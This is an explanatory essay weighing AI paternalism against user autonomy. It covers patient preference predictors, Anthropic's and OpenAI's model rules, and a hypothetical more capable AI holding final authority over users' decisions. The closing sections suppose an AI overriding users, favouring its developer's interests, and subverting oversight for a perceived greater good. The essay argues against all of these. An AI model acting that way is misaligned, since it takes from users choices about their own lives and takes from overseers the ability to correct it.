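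The bail judges also had authority even though their predictions were inaccurate, but the law gave them that authority for the benefit of the public and the defendants, so using it badly is a good reason to take it away. A user's authority over their own life does not exist for anyone else's benefit, so a poor record is a much weaker reason to remove it. Recht's objection that people care more about their own case than about the average is also stronger here, because the person who objects is the one who will live with the result.

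The right to err covers a user's decision about their own job but not, for example, a decision to spend a sick father's money. It also gives the AI no reason to leave people misinformed. A user who turns down the job because of a false belief about rents has not really chosen between the two lives available to them, and giving them the correct figure helps them do so.

Making a choice may also partly determine what a person prefers. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents. She might become frustrated only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, and her desire to be a painter might form as she thinks about the question. Before that conversation, she might have had no settled preference for an AI to find. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that people constitute themselves by making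 decisions in which they identify with a desire.

The same theory gives some support to the other side. Frankfurt distinguished what people want from what they want to want. An addict may ask for a drug while wishing to be free of the desire, and an AI that grants the request does not serve the person's considered aims. But helping someone reflect on a wish is different from deciding for them what they would conclude. Brown argues that people learn about themselves largely through others' advice. In one example, a mother asks her son, who wants to become an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news several times a month, which helps him choose but leaves the decision to him.

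### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Sometimes the person cannot choose. Suppose a man is unconscious after a severe stroke, and someone must decide whether to put him on a ventilator. Most people never write down their wishes for this, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that written instructions often fail to cover what happens. A relative, perhaps his daughter, usually decides.

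As *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains, the guiding principle in many countries is *substituted judgment*, which requires the daughter to make the decision her father would have made, even if she would prefer another or thinks another is best. If nobody can tell what he would have wanted, the usual alternative is to choose whatever best promotes his welfare.

Relatives often guess wrong about which treatments a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues as finding that relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says relatives do no better than chance. Both can be true only if "chance" includes guessing from base rates. If 68% of patients want a certain treatment, someone who answers yes for every patient will be right 68% of the time without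 knowing anything about them.

A statistical rule could at least use such base rates well. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and what treatment they would want in various imagined situations. A model fitted to the answers would estimate what an unconscious patient would choose. Rid and Wendler argued that the predictor would predict an average person's preferences at least as accurately as relatives do.

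Critics replied, much as Allport did about parole, that group figures give no information about this man's own values. A later proposal therefore replaces the survey with a language model trained further on the patient's own writing and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend this *personalised* predictor in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* and report an early test of a similar prototype built with other machine-learning methods. Starke and Jox, who had criticised the proposal, helped to develop the prototype. Its average accuracy reached 70.6%.

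The prototype's 70.6% accuracy is about level with the 68% for relatives. The two figures come from different studies, with different people and questions, so they cannot show that the prototype is better. Even in a direct comparison, researchers would need each method to predict about 5,000 separate decisions to reliably detect a difference of 2.6 percentage points.

Changes in patients' preferences may limit how accurately their wishes can be predicted. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. If that rate applied to each decision, a perfect record of what a patient once wanted would match what they want now about 70% of the time.

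Nobody can check a prediction of what an unconscious patient would want by asking him. He may die without regaining consciousness, or recover with an outlook changed by the illness. Researchers instead present imaginary cases to people who can still decide, and compare their answers with the predictions of relatives and models. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. These are reasonable substitutes, but people may feel differently about ventilators when they are healthy than when they are in intensive care.

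#### When the daughter objects

Suppose the predictor estimates that the father would want the ventilator, and the daughter insists that he would refuse. If the predictor is right 70.6% of the time, the daughter is right 68% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the odds that he would want it are (0.706/0.294) ÷ (0.68/0.32), or about 1.13 to 1, which is a 53% chance. If both had said he would want it, the chance would have been about 84%. Neither is enough more accurate than the other to settle a disagreement, so the daughter's reasons matter most.

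A daughter deciding for her incapacitated father may want to refuse a ventilator that an AI predicts he would accept. She may know of a broken leg, a decisive fact that the AI lacks. For example, her father may have watched a friend die on a ventilator last month and told her he would never accept one. She may instead be unable to bear the thought of him surviving with severe disabilities. That is her own preference, and it does not count under substituted judgment, which requires her to choose as he would. Or she may wrongly believe that ventilators are always permanent, in which case a doctor can correct her.

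The proposals mostly treat the predictor as an aid. Earp and colleagues describe it as support for relatives, who may find the decision less stressful with a prediction based on information about the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that a prediction should be only one component of the decision. This lets the daughter's fact count, but it could also let her substitute her own preference for her father's. A hospital could reduce that risk by asking her what he said or did that supports her view.

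In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If the father's messages contain relevant evidence of his wishes, people can read them directly, with their context. If they contain none, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what people like him tend to want. The argument is convincing when one message is decisive, such as a clear statement about ventilators. It is weaker when the evidence consists of hundreds of small hints, because people have a poor record of combining them and a model may do better.

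Predictors could also be least accurate for people whose wishes hospitals have recorded least. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that medical records often contain too little about the preferences of marginalised patients. Language models also favour some values by default. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study, models giving clinical advice differed in which values they favoured and in how much they responded to a patient's stated preference.

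The daughter's authority depends on accuracy much more than a user's does, because she is deciding about her father's life rather than her own. If a predictor one day reached 90% accuracy while relatives stayed at 68%, the argument for following it would be strong. Even then, some patients might want their daughter to decide although she is more likely to guess wrong, and that is also a wish about their own care. Earp and colleagues discuss having the model draft written instructions while the patient can still approve or change them.

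### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

An AI can ask a user who is awake and talking what they want, and its prediction is a poor substitute for their answer. The two leading developers largely adopt this view in their published rules.

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should respect a user's right to decide "about things within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude should also give weight to users' long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Askell and Carlsmith say Claude fails to care for users when it flatters them, encourages unhealthy reliance, moralises, or is condescending about their ability to make informed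 decisions.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants would be "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model, GPT, should consider how users might respond if they had more time to think or saw consequences they had overlooked. For example, it can help a user reflect before sending an angry email, but it should not act on a forecast of where that reflection would lead as if the user had already decided.

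Both companies therefore ask for something close to "warn and yield" in ordinary personal decisions. Under either company's rules, the AI should tell the user why the job looks good, then send the refusal if the user still wants to decline.

Anthropic and OpenAI also set some firm limits. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, a shorter account of the constitution, explains that the company keeps fixed prohibitions for a few high-stakes behaviours and otherwise relies on judgment, because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Claude may also decline other requests if it is open about doing so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

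The rules are less helpful when the user hasn't mentioned a relevant fact. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but avoid asking more than necessary during simple tasks. "Decline the offer" is a clear instruction whether the user's father is ill or the user has the rents wrong. Voicing a concern might prompt either user to explain. OpenAI's rule comes closer to covering these cases. In Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should check when it expects that the user might not endorse the request on reflection. This still depends on the AI's own estimate of when people will have regrets. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the model and the reader without guidance on hard cases.

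Written rules are also weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### A far more capable AI with the final say

The case for giving an AI final authority over people's decisions becomes stronger as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI far more capable than today's had that authority, and moving were better for 99% of the users it told to move. If users objected at the same rates as before, a user who was told to move but wanted to stay would be right only about 2% of the time.

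Such an AI might also find the missing fact itself, by reading about the father's illness in the user's email or working out which question would reveal it. An AI that could read nearly everything a person writes would rarely miss such facts.

Some facts would still exist only in the person's experience, such as how lonely they felt the last time they lived far from their friends. A capable AI might infer much of this from old messages or tone of voice, but its inferences would need checking, and the person's own account is usually the best evidence available.

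Other facts may not exist until the person chooses. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that the user would be glad of either choice a year later, because they would build a life around old friends if they stayed and around the job if they moved. The AI then can't determine which option is right for this user by predicting better. If little is lost whoever decides, as a defender of the AI could reply, then nothing is lost by letting the user decide, and the user at least gets to choose which of the two people to become.

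Giving the AI final authority could also lead people to tell it less. Explaining a painful family matter takes effort, and people have no reason to make that effort if they expect the decision to stay the same. The AI would then miss facts that might have corrected it. Defenders of this authority can fairly answer that it does not require ignoring people. If the AI often changed its decision after hearing a good reason, users would have a strong incentive to speak.

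That answer may lead people who simply want to stay to invent a sick parent, if no other reason will change the AI's decision. In the earlier example, a seriously ill parent had a likelihood ratio of 50. If a tenth of the users without an ill parent claimed to have one, the ratio would fall to about 3. A report of illness would then raise the chance that staying is better only from 20% to 44%, and the AI would overrule a user whose father really was ill. Under warn and yield, users have little reason to lie, because they can stay without an excuse.

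A very capable AI might detect most lies about illness, perhaps by checking medical records, though the family would lose some privacy. It would have much more trouble checking a claim about how much someone values their friends. Experiments could test whether people would withhold or invent reasons by comparing what users disclose to an AI that decides with what they disclose to one that only advises.

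If an AI always overruled users who disagreed with it, some of its errors would also go undetected. Nobody would learn how those users would have fared by following their own judgment, just as nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved on release. The AI could become less accurate as cities, jobs and families changed, and there would be no record of successful objections to reveal the decline. It could keep such a record by letting some randomly chosen users overrule it, but it would then give up its authority in the cases where its defenders think authority does the most good.

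Accuracy also does not guarantee good aims. An AI could predict perfectly how a move would affect a user and still prefer the outcome that suited its developer. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training could have given it mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. Oversight here means that appropriate people can stop or correct the AI, not that the AI must obey each user.

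Developers disagree about how to keep such a check effective. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter reports a view that training models only to follow orders is safer than giving them long-term goals. On this view, a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should subvert oversight for the greater good. The opposite worry is that an obedient model has no reason to refuse a harmful order. Either way, more accurate predictions would not by themselves make it safe to remove the check.

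The best remaining argument for letting the AI decide is that if the choice belongs to the user, the user can hand it over. Someone who knows that they manage money badly might ask an AI to control their pension and ignore their objections during a market crash. Honoring that request respects their autonomy and may keep them from repeating a mistake. But the argument supports only authority that people have granted and can take back, perhaps after a waiting period. If the AI's authority were final, a user who later found a good reason to end the arrangement could not do so.
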